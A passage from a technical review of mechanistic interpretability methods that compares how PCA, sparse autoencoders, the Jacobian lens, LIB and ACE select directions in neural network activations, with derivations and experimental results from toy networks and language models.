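Stein's lemma connects this to the J-lens. If x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average gradient of a function g is Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)]. When g is the probability of the word, this expression is proportional to the template, and the average gradient is roughly what the J-lens measures. In the two-coordinate example, inputs with a high y differ from the rest along (10, 2), the ACE direction, and multiplying by the inverse covariance gives (0.1, 2), the gradient. The match is only approximate because real activations are not normally distributed and the next word depends on more than one activation vector.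 Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early.

### Dictionaries trained with derivatives

The training objective of an ordinary sparse autoencoder does not include the model's output. One way to account for the output is to filter the activations first. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (*Shaped SAEs*, 2026) take the SVD of the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ. They call the directions with the largest singular values "live" and the rest "quiet", and project the activations onto the live directions before training the autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, they kept 1,536 of 2,304 directions.

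They also changed the autoencoder. A learned linear map first transforms the input, and the same set of unit vectors then both detects features and rebuilds the activation. On SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, they measured how well a classifier could recognise properties of a text from a handful of coordinates. The new autoencoder beat the existing ones they tested, but most of the gain came from its design, and the Jacobian filter helped consistently in only one of the four main settings. The filter was more useful without an autoencoder. At both layers tested, a classifier using a few coordinates of the filtered activations outperformed one using the same number of raw coordinates. On a broader benchmark of 113 datasets, the new autoencoder brought only marginal gains.

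These scores measure only decodability. A separate test gives better evidence of whether the model uses the live directions. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues removed the quiet third of the stream and scored the model's prediction loss on a scale from 0 (the whole activation set to zero) to 100 (the intact model). The model scored 95 at layer 12 and 92 at layer 20. The live directions carry most of what the model needs for prediction, but removing the quiet ones still hurts it noticeably, as expected if some of them matter only in particular contexts or have effects that cancel in the average.

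Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2025, use derivatives during training. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues describe them as treating the input and output of an MLP layer together and seeking sparsity in the input features, the output features and the connections between them. The goal resembles LIB's, but a dictionary can have more features than dimensions, which removes LIB's most restrictive assumption.

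Researchers can also train a dictionary on the output directly and let backpropagation supply the derivatives. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained some of their neutrino dictionaries to preserve the predicted direction, with an optional second loss term of adjustable weight for reconstructing the activation. When they included that term, the features that affected the prediction aligned closely with the sensitive directions from the Jacobian (cosine similarity of about 0.8), even though the two methods are quite different. But none of the features that affected the prediction matched a physical property that the researchers could name. The dictionaries did contain a feature for bright, clean events, but the direction head did not use it.

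## What the mathematics says each basis selects

Activations can vary widely along a direction that hardly affects the output. A direction can also affect the output strongly but in opposite ways in different contexts. PCA, gradient methods and the Jacobian lens treat these cases differently, and short calculations show which directions each favours.

### Massive activations and the first principal component

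A few extremely large values can determine the result of PCA. Language models have such values, called *massive activations*, in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often including the first. Early MLP layers produce these activations, which turn their positions into *attention sinks* that draw attention from later tokens largely regardless of the text's content.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten open models. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, its share was 93–94 per cent at layers 3 and 12 but 11 per cent at the final layer. Leaving out the first token position cut the share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97 per cent to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same step made almost no difference, and PC1 still held 99.7 per cent.

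The model depends on the PC1 direction, since deleting the weights that produce massive activations can badly damage its predictions. But this direction carries little information about the content of the text, which is what researchers usually hope to find.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem, because their reconstruction error also weights directions by variance. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained fraction of the total. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1.

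The choice of dictionary directions is also affected. Suppose PC1 is the first axis and the activation is (10, 0). A dictionary can rebuild it as 10 times (1, 0), or as 6.25 times (0.8, 0.6) plus 6.25 times (0.8, −0.6). An SAE that simply keeps the 64 largest entries can use either, and its objective does not favour the first. Deleting the (0.8, 0.6) direction leaves (5, −3.75), which has an error in the second coordinate, where the activation was zero. The deletion looks very damaging, although the direction exists only because of how this dictionary split up PC1.

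Something like this happens in practice. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them raised the prediction loss, then looked for the top 50 in a second SAE trained from a different random seed. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. A penalty on the total size of the entries favours the single aligned direction, which needs a total of 10 instead of 12.5. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that had a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

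### Influence without variance

The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because its formula does not include the variance of the activations, but this also means that its directions may have any variance. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two coordinates. Suppose the averaged Jacobian responds only to the first coordinate, and the coordinates have variances β and 1, respectively. The selected direction then explains β/(1 + β) of the total variance. Because the response is linear, changing β can bring this fraction arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 without changing any derivative.

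Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space component never exceeded 10 per cent of the variance. This is compatible with the theory, but 90 per cent would have been too, so the figure is not evidence for or against the causal importance of the J-space.

### Units and parameterization

In the two-coordinate example, y = 0.1·h₁ + 2·h₂, changing the units of h₁ changes how the two activations compare under PCA and under the gradient, but not under standard deviation times gradient. This matters if a real network could have stored h₁ at a different scale and still computed the same thing.

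A ReLU neuron has a fixed direction but an arbitrary scale, because multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes nothing downstream. PCA on ReLU neurons therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Attention heads have even more freedom. A head scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged.

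In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize from such cases that if a change of parameters alters a quantity but preserves the model's function, that quantity is a property of the parameterization and not of the model. They apply this rule to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. The method may still work well, but the angles between keys cannot explain what the model computes.

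PCA does better under this rule in the residual stream, where normalisation restricts the allowed changes of coordinates to rotations. Rotating the activations rotates their principal components in the same way, and the same holds for the eigenvectors of the gradient second-moment matrix M. Both sets of directions are therefore well defined in the stream, though they may not be meaningful.

Combining activations with gradients removes the dependence on units more generally. If an invertible matrix R changes the activations from h to Rh and the later weights compensate, the covariance C becomes RCRᵀ and M becomes R⁻ᵀMR⁻¹. The product CM then becomes R(CM)R⁻¹, so its eigenvalues stay the same and its eigenvectors transform as the activations do. The eigenvectors of C or M alone generally don't transform this way. In the two-coordinate example, CM has one non-zero eigenvalue, 5, with eigenvector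 (10, 2), which is the direction that ACE finds.

The same algebra gives the following results for the methods described so far. "Unchanged" means the result describes the same thing in the new coordinates.

| | after a rotation | after any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|
| principal components | unchanged | changed |
| eigenvectors of M | unchanged | changed |
| SAE reconstruction error | unchanged | changed |
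| LIB coordinates | unchanged | unchanged, apart from signs and cutoffs |
| ACE core | unchanged | unchanged |
| ACE's projection onto the core | unchanged | changed |
| Jacobian lens's ranking of tokens | unchanged | unchanged |
| J-space coordinates and coordinate swaps | unchanged | changed |

The two ACE rows differ because changing the units changes which directions are orthogonal, and so changes the orthogonal projection. In the original units, keeping only the core gave an output whose correlation with y was 0.47. With h₁ rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the core direction becomes (1, 2), which is also the new gradient, and keeping only the core reproduces y exactly. A change of units alone can thus turn a poor result on ACE's test into a perfect one. The J-lens's token scores do not depend on the coordinate system, but the nearest point in the J-space does, because it depends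 on how distance is measured.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people actually use. But they reply that anyone who wants to generalise from it must first show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs.

#### The loss-landscape argument

LIB's independence from units was a design goal. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that many settings of a network's weights give the same outputs. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies such models, predicts that training favours solutions with more of this freedom and that these solutions generalise better. A description of the network that leaves out the free directions might then be easier to interpret.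 The argument runs as follows:

1. Measure the effect of a change in the weights by the mean squared difference between the new outputs and the original ones. This loss is zero at the current weights, so for small changes its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, determines it.
2. A weight W_ij multiplies the activation f_j and adds the result to p_i, an input of the next layer. The derivative of an output with respect to W_ij is therefore f_j times the derivative of that output with respect to p_i.
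3. Each entry of the Hessian is then an average of products of two activations and two derivatives.
4. If activations and derivatives are independent, and different layers can be treated separately, this average splits into two factors. One is the average product of activations, and the other is the average product of derivatives.

To this order, a change in the weights therefore has no effect on the output if it acts on a direction in which the activations are always zero or writes to a direction that does not affect the output. Finding the directions that matter requires both matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for a basis that diagonalises both, which they call the Interaction Basis. LIB is the variant that uses derivatives of the next layer instead of the final one.

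Linear changes of coordinates don't affect this basis. Whitening turns the activation matrix into the identity whatever the original coordinates were, so two whitened versions of the same layer can differ only by a rotation. The eigenvectors of M rotate in the same way, which cancels the difference. This fails only if two eigenvalues are equal, because any rotation within their shared plane gives equally good eigenvectors. In practice, dropping directions with "near-zero" variance also makes the result depend on units, because the cutoff is a number in some unit.

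This derivation gives limited support for LIB as a causal basis. The independence assumptions in step 4 are strong, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The derivation also identifies directions that a researcher can discard, but it does not show that the axes chosen for the remaining space are variables in the model's algorithm. In a linear network, the basis provably connects each coordinate to at most one coordinate in the next layer. No such proof exists for real networks, and the claim that the basis should be more interpretable was a conjecture.

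### The causal inner product

A similar ambiguity arises at the unembedding. A token's logit is λ·γ, where λ is the normalised final vector and γ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A need not be a rotation here, because normalisation has already happened. The output probabilities alone therefore don't determine whether the direction from "king" to "queen" is at right angles to the direction from "king" to "roi".

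Park and colleagues proposed to settle the matter with a requirement about meaning. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, as gender and language can, and they look for an inner product that makes such concepts orthogonal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which reviews their framework, describes a concrete version based on tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. With Σ as the covariance of the unembedding rows, it is

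⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent method, which is to whiten the rows and then take ordinary dot products. Replacing γ with Aγ turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, so the A's cancel in the dot products. LIB's whitening produces the same cancellation using the covariance of the activations. Park and colleagues' covariance doesn't use activations, and it gives a rare token as much weight as "the".

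An inner product also converts between displacements, which researchers add to activations, and readout directions, whose dot product with an activation gives a score. Software stores the two identically. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion between them works in every coordinate system unless one first chooses an inner product. In the two-coordinate example, the readout direction for y is the gradient (0.1, 2), and multiplying it by the covariance gives the displacement (10, 2). J-lens vectors are readout directions, but a coordinate swap adds multiples of them to the activation. The swap therefore assumes that the ordinary dot product in the residual stream is the right inner product for the conversion.

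The evidence for the causal inner product is weaker than its name suggests. *When Language Representations Interact* treats inner products near zero as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. But Yao and colleagues report an objection by Golechha and colleagues that most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening can make them more so. Near-zero products would be informative only if separable concepts had products closer to zero than other pairs did. "Causal" refers to how separable concepts are defined, and the formula involves no intervention on the model.

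### Averaging Jacobians or their squares

Gradient methods also disagree among themselves. Suppose the gradient of an output with respect to h₁ is +3 in half of all contexts and −3 in the other half, while the gradient with respect to h₂ is always 1. The average gradient is (0, 1), so a method that averages Jacobians selects h₂ and ignores h₁. The second-moment matrix is

M = | 9 0 |
  | 0 1 |

and its top eigenvector is h₁. The two methods choose directions at right angles to each other from the same derivatives.

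Language gives plenty of opportunity for such sign changes. A coordinate for approval might raise the probability of "good" in a plain sentence and lower it after "not". In general, M is the sum of two parts,

E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + E[(J − E[J])ᵀ(J − E[J])]

The first part comes from the average effect, and the second from how much the effect differs between contexts. In the example, the two parts are diag(0, 1) and diag(9, 0). Averaging Jacobians discards the second part.

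M is the right summary for questions about the size of an effect. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026), a study of vision networks and mouse visual cortex, proves a version of this for small random perturbations. If the perturbations have covariance C_η, the expected squared response is the trace of C_ηM to first order, and no smaller summary gives the correct value for every C_η. But M does not record which way the output moves. That information is necessary for attaching a word to a direction with the J-lens, because "adding this raises the logit of *spider*" is a useful label only if the sign of the effect is fairly constant.

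Either kind of average can hide structure that is present in every context. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(1, 0.1) in half the contexts and diag(0.1, 1) in the rest. Each Jacobian scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average is 0.55 times the identity, and M, which averages squares, is 0.505 times the identity, so both averages scale all directions equally. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models and found that the singular values and vectors of the average differed from those of the individual matrices. The J-lens therefore may not describe what the model does on a typical prompt.

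### Magnitude and coherence

What the lens does select has an exact description. Ostrow and colleagues write K for the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final layer τ tokens later, in a context c. The averaged Jacobian J is the mean of K over contexts and over lags τ from 1 to some maximum. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues' standard version, it leaves out the effect on the current position. For a unit direction v, they define three numbers:

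- *magnitude*, a = E_{c,τ}‖Kv‖, the average size of the response
- *lag coherence*, ρ_τ = E_c‖E_τ Kv‖ / a, which is 1 if the response is the same at every later token and falls towards 0 if it keeps changing direction
- *context coherence*, ρ_c = ‖E_{c,τ} Kv‖ / E_c‖E_τ Kv‖, which does the same for changes between contexts

Multiplying them cancels the denominators and leaves the gain of the lens, ‖Jv‖ = a·ρ_τ·ρ_c. The top right singular vector of J is the direction with the largest product. Extending the earlier example to later tokens shows how the factors separate:

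| effect on the output | magnitude | lag coherence | context coherence | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +3 in half the contexts, −3 in the rest | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| alternates between +3 and −3 from token to token | 3 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |

A document's topic should have high lag coherence because it affects many later words in much the same way. Grammatical information that changes with each word should have low lag coherence. Ostrow and colleagues propose recovering such information with a family of lenses that weight the lags by a wave of a chosen frequency before averaging. The ordinary lens has frequency zero.

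The factorization holds for any collection of matrices, so it cannot by itself show that language models have coherent directions. The researchers therefore tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They fitted a lens from the middle layer of each model on 512 Wikipedia articles and took its top 50 singular vectors. They then measured the three factors on other kinds of text, including news, poems, recipes and contract clauses, at lags of up to 128 tokens. They compared these vectors with directions from PCA, random draws, and two methods that use the order of the tokens. Slow feature analysis finds the directions along which activations change least from one token to the next, and dynamical components analysis finds those along which past activity best predicts future activity.

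In all four models, each factor fell steadily from the first J-lens direction to the fiftieth, and the J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones. The other methods produced much less orderly rankings, but PCA directions still had large magnitudes, which in Qwen3-14B matched those of the J-lens directions after the fifth direction. Variance and influence overlap considerably in these models, although they can be unrelated in principle.

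The lens should do well on this comparison, since its directions maximise the product of the three factors on the text used to fit it. The ordering also carried over to different genres, which is more informative because it means the models have directions with fairly stable effects. The experiment covered one layer per model and one fitting dataset.

These results concern singular vectors, whereas the J-lens assigns directions to tokens. Each J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the right singular vectors of J. A singular vector's weight is its gain times the dot product between the direction it produces in the final layer and the token's unembedding row. A J-lens vector therefore gives more weight to coherent directions, but the vectors for two tokens can be made mostly of the same ones. The theory also predicts that averaging will shrink or remove a coordinate that plays a definite part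 in an algorithm but pushes the output in different directions depending on the question.

### The lens as an expected future readout

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as a prediction. Let f(h) be the average of the final-layer vectors at the current and later positions, treated as a function of one middle-layer activation h. The best linear prediction of f(h) from h, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

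W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If h follows a normal distribution, this slope equals the average Jacobian of f by Stein's lemma. On this interpretation, the J-lens estimates the model's average final-layer activation from this point on, and the unembedding converts that estimate into words.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, and massive activations are the clearest example. Suppose a coordinate h is −1 or 1 equally often at 99 per cent of positions and 100 at the other 1 per cent, and that the later layers compute min(h, 2). The average derivative is 0.99, but the least-squares slope is about 0.03 because the rare values of 100 dominate the fit. The average derivative describes the ordinary positions much better, so the objection counts against this interpretation of the lens more than against the lens itself.

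Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap between the two slopes. The gap depends on how far the distribution of h departs from normal and how this departure correlates with the output. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the error from nonlinearity were smaller when the middle layer was closer to the output. This fits the lens's poor performance in early layers and suggests that the "expected readout" interpretation is best where few layers remain.

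W* and the average Jacobian also differ, whatever the shape of the distribution, because later outputs depend on activations at many positions and those activations are correlated. A regression on one activation attributes to it effects that its neighbours cause, whereas a derivative holds the neighbours fixed. The average Jacobian is therefore closer to a causal quantity than W* is, even if W* predicts the final layer more accurately.

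Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the squared size of the pair's Jacobian. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total, and the concentration increased with depth. The largest values were either close to the diagonal, where a position affects itself or its near neighbours, or in the rows and columns of a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. The "future" in the expected future readout is thus mostly the next few tokens and a few special positions. Large Jacobians could distort the average in the way that massive activations distort PCA, but Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing means with medians made little difference to how well the lens worked in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

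## Tests of gradient-based bases from toy networks to GPT-2

The mathematics determines which directions each method selects, but only experiments can show whether a network computes with them. Small networks are the easiest to test because the experimenter can choose a task whose solution is already known. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, because a small network trained on one task has few variables to represent and plenty of dimensions for them, which is probably not true of a language model.

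### LIB on modular addition

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to add two numbers x and y modulo 113 (100 + 20 gives 7). Earlier work had shown that networks solve this task with a "clock" algorithm. They represent each number as an angle, add the angles, and score each candidate answer a in proportion to cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113). For any single frequency k, this cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.998 for the highest-scoring wrong answer, so networks combine several frequencies to widen the gap.

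A good basis should therefore have coordinates that each follow one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues took the ten most important coordinates of every layer and counted those for which a single wave explained over 90 per cent of the variance. Across the five networks, LIB had 74 and PCA had 68. LIB's lead came entirely from one network, where it had 13 and PCA had 5. In the other four, PCA led by 63 to 61.

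LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network does not use. The researchers inspected the first 25 coordinates between the attention and MLP layers in each network and counted those that received input from the previous layer but had no visible connection to the next. They found 14 in the PCA bases and 3 in the LIB bases. PCA also had many unused coordinates just before the unembedding, but applying PCA after that linear map would avoid them.

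To compare how sparse the interactions were, the researchers counted the edges that each interaction graph needed to keep accuracy above 99.9 per cent. To delete the edge from coordinate j to coordinate i, they computed the next layer with j set to zero and kept only the resulting value of i. They took all other values in that layer from the normal run, then ran the remaining layers as usual. They deleted edges in order of estimated size, smallest first, so one important edge with a small estimate can stop the process early.

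Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks. Across the MLP layer, it needed fewer in three and more in two. When the researchers removed whole coordinates instead of edges, LIB usually needed slightly fewer than PCA to preserve accuracy, but the difference depended heavily on the seed. In one network, a clustering algorithm mostly separated the main frequencies (49, 38 and 36) into different modules, but the researchers had chosen that network as the best example and adjusted the clustering for it. The modules in the other four were less distinct.

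### An image classifier

The results were more consistent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. In every layer of every network, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In one network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, although there are 3,600 possible connections between the two hidden layers. The networks classified only about 47 per cent of images correctly, compared with 41 per cent for logistic regression on the pixels, and they probably rely on simple cues such as colour and brightness.

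LIB also found one coordinate per layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. The researchers measured the separation with AUC, the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The last layer's coordinate alone had an AUC of 0.932, almost as high as the full network's 0.946.

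Whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle explained only 54 per cent of this coordinate's variance, so the coordinate might have had a second function. To test this, the researchers replaced its value with the average for the image's true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The coordinate therefore affects the classification in the way expected from its label. It could still have a second function, because the replacement also gave the network the correct category, and the benefit of that could outweigh a smaller loss from removing the second function.

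### LIB on language models

The gains mostly disappeared in language models. In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the first four LIB coordinates. One marked the first token, one changed steadily with position, and two rose and fell with position in a wave. PCA found very similar coordinates. Most of the other coordinates the researchers inspected had no clear meaning in either basis. Coordinate 109 had its highest activations mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its intermediate activations.

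For the sparsity test, they allowed the prediction loss to rise by 0.1, which they acknowledged was a fairly large increase. They could then delete 80 to 95 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small with either basis. LIB was slightly sparser in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on children's stories, LIB was sparser in every attention and MLP layer.

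The researchers computed the Jacobians for TinyStories-1M on 10 million tokens, about 20 times as many as for GPT-2 small, so more data might have helped the larger model too. They did not try this because, with 768 coordinates on each side, even raising the share of deletable edges from 80 to 90 per cent would have left about 59,000 edges, too many for the graph to be useful.

In a summary, Bushnaq and colleagues called the work "mostly a negative result". They suspected that LIB's central assumption, that a layer has no more features than dimensions, is false for language models. A reader suggested that LIB might instead have missed important connections through attention heads whose gradients are close to zero. According to a reply, this is unlikely to be the main problem, because averaging the gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results.

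Superposition is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it. LIB would also fail if different parts of the next layer used the same activations along incompatible sets of directions, because no single basis could then give every part few connections. Apollo Research, the group behind LIB, later became more sceptical of the general approach. Its *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations instead of the features the model computes with. This criticism applies more directly to PCA than to LIB, which uses derivatives between layers.

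### ACE and its two ablation tests

Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) only has to find the core for one task, whereas LIB has to make a whole layer interpretable. Schiffman judges a core by two ablations. The core is *sufficient* if the network still performs the task when only the core varies between inputs, and *necessary* if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

A subspace can pass one test and fail the other. If a network stores the same information in two places, either copy may be sufficient, but neither is necessary. Conversely, removing the direction of massive activations could ruin performance even though that direction carries little information about the text. The full activation space passes both tests trivially, so the result is informative only if the core is small.

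#### A Markov chain

The simplest task was to predict a sequence with four possible states. At each step, the sequence repeats its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one, so the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent and chance is 25 per cent. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional hidden states. In each, ACE selected a three-dimensional core without using any ablation results. Accuracy was 74.8 per cent both for the intact networks and with only the core kept, but between 24 and 26 per cent with the core removed. Three dimensions would be expected because the prediction depends only on the current state, and four points span at most three dimensions around their mean.

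Schiffman then fitted a linear map that predicts the core's coordinates at the next step from the current ones. In all three networks, its eigenvalues, which describe how the map stretches and rotates vectors, were 0.75 ± 0.25i and about 0.5. These match the eigenvalues of the true transition matrix, apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every such matrix has. Any coordinates that accurately record the current state would give these eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues come from the order of states in the data. The ablations are therefore better evidence that the network uses the core.

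PCA found the subspace as well as ACE did. In twelve networks, the first three principal components spanned almost exactly the same space as ACE's core and passed both tests. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 75 per cent. But ACE made it clearer how many directions to keep. Three or four captured 99.9 per cent of its combined measure of activity and sensitivity, whereas PCA needed 43 to 46 to capture 99.9 per cent of the variance.

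#### Modular addition and redundancy

Schiffman also trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. These networks *grok*, meaning that they first memorize the training examples and their accuracy on new ones jumps much later, here at around epoch 800. The candidate cores failed both tests before the jump and passed them afterwards. Schiffman fitted a linear map from the average core activation for each answer to the average for the next answer. When the networks grokked, the map's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, as they should if adding 1 is a rotation. The fit did not assume such a clock algorithm.

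At epoch 2,000, keeping the first 10 ACE directions preserved the networks' accuracy on average, and removing the first 18 reduced it to chance. When the same directions were in random order, these results required keeping 44 or removing 49. ACE's ranking is therefore informative, although Schiffman used ablations here to help choose the final size of the core.

With continued training, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of directions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but more had to be removed to destroy performance. Schiffman attributes the growth to *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the correct answer needs a lead of 1 over its competitors, a single wave of amplitude 1 can produce it with a squared size of 1, but two waves of amplitude ½ can produce it with a total squared size of ½. Weight decay therefore favours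 many redundant waves. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after the networks had grokked, the cores stayed compact.

The same theory predicts that networks grok sooner when more waves are available. The delay before grokking shortened as the modulus increased from 31 to 101, and further experiments suggested that the larger training sets were not the reason. This result means that the size of the subspace a causal test finds necessary depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

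#### Subject–verb agreement

Schiffman next applied ACE to six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Schiffman used prompts such as "The key to the cabinets" to test whether the models matched the verb to the subject ("key") or to the distracting noun ("cabinets"). In all six, ACE found a single direction in a late layer. The scores below are the AUC for separating plural from singular subjects by the model's preference for plural verbs.

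| condition | lowest and highest AUC across six models |
|---|---|
| intact model | 0.81–0.93 |
| only the core varies | 0.92–1.00 |
| core removed | 0.10–0.24 |
| core reflected about its mean | 0.02–0.09 |

Keeping only the core improved performance, presumably because this removed the influence of the distracting noun. Removing the core gave scores well below chance, so the rest of the activation still pushed the models toward the wrong verb form. The distracting noun had the opposite number from the subject in these prompts, so the models may have matched the verb to that noun. Schiffman also compared directions on prompts in which the two nouns varied independently. On these prompts, ACE's direction passed both tests, but the first principal component and a direction taken from the unembedding matrix did not. The difference between the average activations for singular and plural subjects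 gave nearly the same direction as ACE, so a much simpler method can work on this task.

It is less certain what the direction represents. In GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2, the chosen point was after the final layer, where a direction could represent the choice of verb rather than the subject's number. Generated text provides some evidence that the direction represents the subject's number. Reflecting it made GPT-2 Medium write "all men is created equal", and also caused errors with verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the direction, such as "artificial intelligence have". Schiffman set the strength of the intervention separately for each token, just high enough to reverse the preference between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were", so errors with those four verbs are expected and errors with other verbs are more informative.

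#### Indirect objects

The hardest task was *indirect object identification*. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Schiffman first looked for a core at the final token and found one of 7 to 21 dimensions in each of the six models. Keeping only this core preserved the answer perfectly, and reflecting it reversed the answer. Removing it still left the AUC between 0.80 and 1.00, so the core was sufficient for the answer but not necessary.

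Schiffman then extracted cores at both the repeated name and the final token, using pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. Removing both cores brought performance close to chance. The table compares this with removing the same number of principal components or random directions.

| model | hidden dimensions | core size (repeated name + final token) | AUC without core | AUC without principal components | AUC without random directions |
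|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 14 + 2 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 12 + 37 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 24 + 38 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 + 35 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 64 + 79 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 60 + 48 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The ACE scores are close to 0.55 because Schiffman chose the smallest cores that met this cutoff. On new sentences and names, removing the cores gave scores of 0.53 to 0.69, so the removal did not fully destroy the behaviour in every model. PCA did about as well as ACE on the sufficiency test, scoring 0.97 or more, but was weaker on the necessity test. The comparison somewhat favours ACE, because it used differences between paired prompts while PCA used unpaired activations. Part of ACE's advantage may therefore come from the pairing instead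 of the Jacobian, and applying PCA to the same differences would help separate the two.

In the same experiment, one direction at the repeated name was enough to decode the correct answer, but moving the activation along it did not reliably change the model's choice. Also adding the difference between the two names reversed the answer in all six models.

Schiffman fitted a linear map from the first core to the second using only ordinary activations. When one prompt's first core replaced another's, the map predicted 61 to 87 per cent of the resulting change in the second core. A map fitted to shuffled pairs predicted almost none. The result goes further than showing that both subspaces matter, because the map predicts how changing one will affect the other.

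### Do independently trained models share a core?

The cores of the three Markov networks were nearly at right angles to each other, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05, so the overlap is about as expected if each network's directions are arbitrary.

Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of coordinates after finding the linear combinations that match best. By this measure, the three cores were almost identical, with correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and at least 0.93. But in the larger set of twelve networks, even random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65, and only the third, at 0.16, clearly separated them from the cores. Searching the full activations for the directions that best matched across networks produced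 directions that failed both ablation tests, so similarity between models is not enough to show that they use a direction.

The modular addition networks all learned the same type of algorithm, based on rotations, but with different frequencies. For subject–verb agreement, correlations between different models' coordinates were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is inevitable when both models track whether a noun is plural, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effects of both nouns' grammatical number.

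The indirect-object experiment gives stronger evidence of a common mechanism. Schiffman took the linear map between the two cores of one model and translated it into another model's coordinates. On average, the translated map predicted 60 per cent of the change in the second model's final-token core, compared with 77 per cent for that model's own map. Schiffman fitted the translation to activations from both models on the same prompts, so the result concerns structure the models share after a linear change of coordinates.

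### The Jacobian lens on hidden variables

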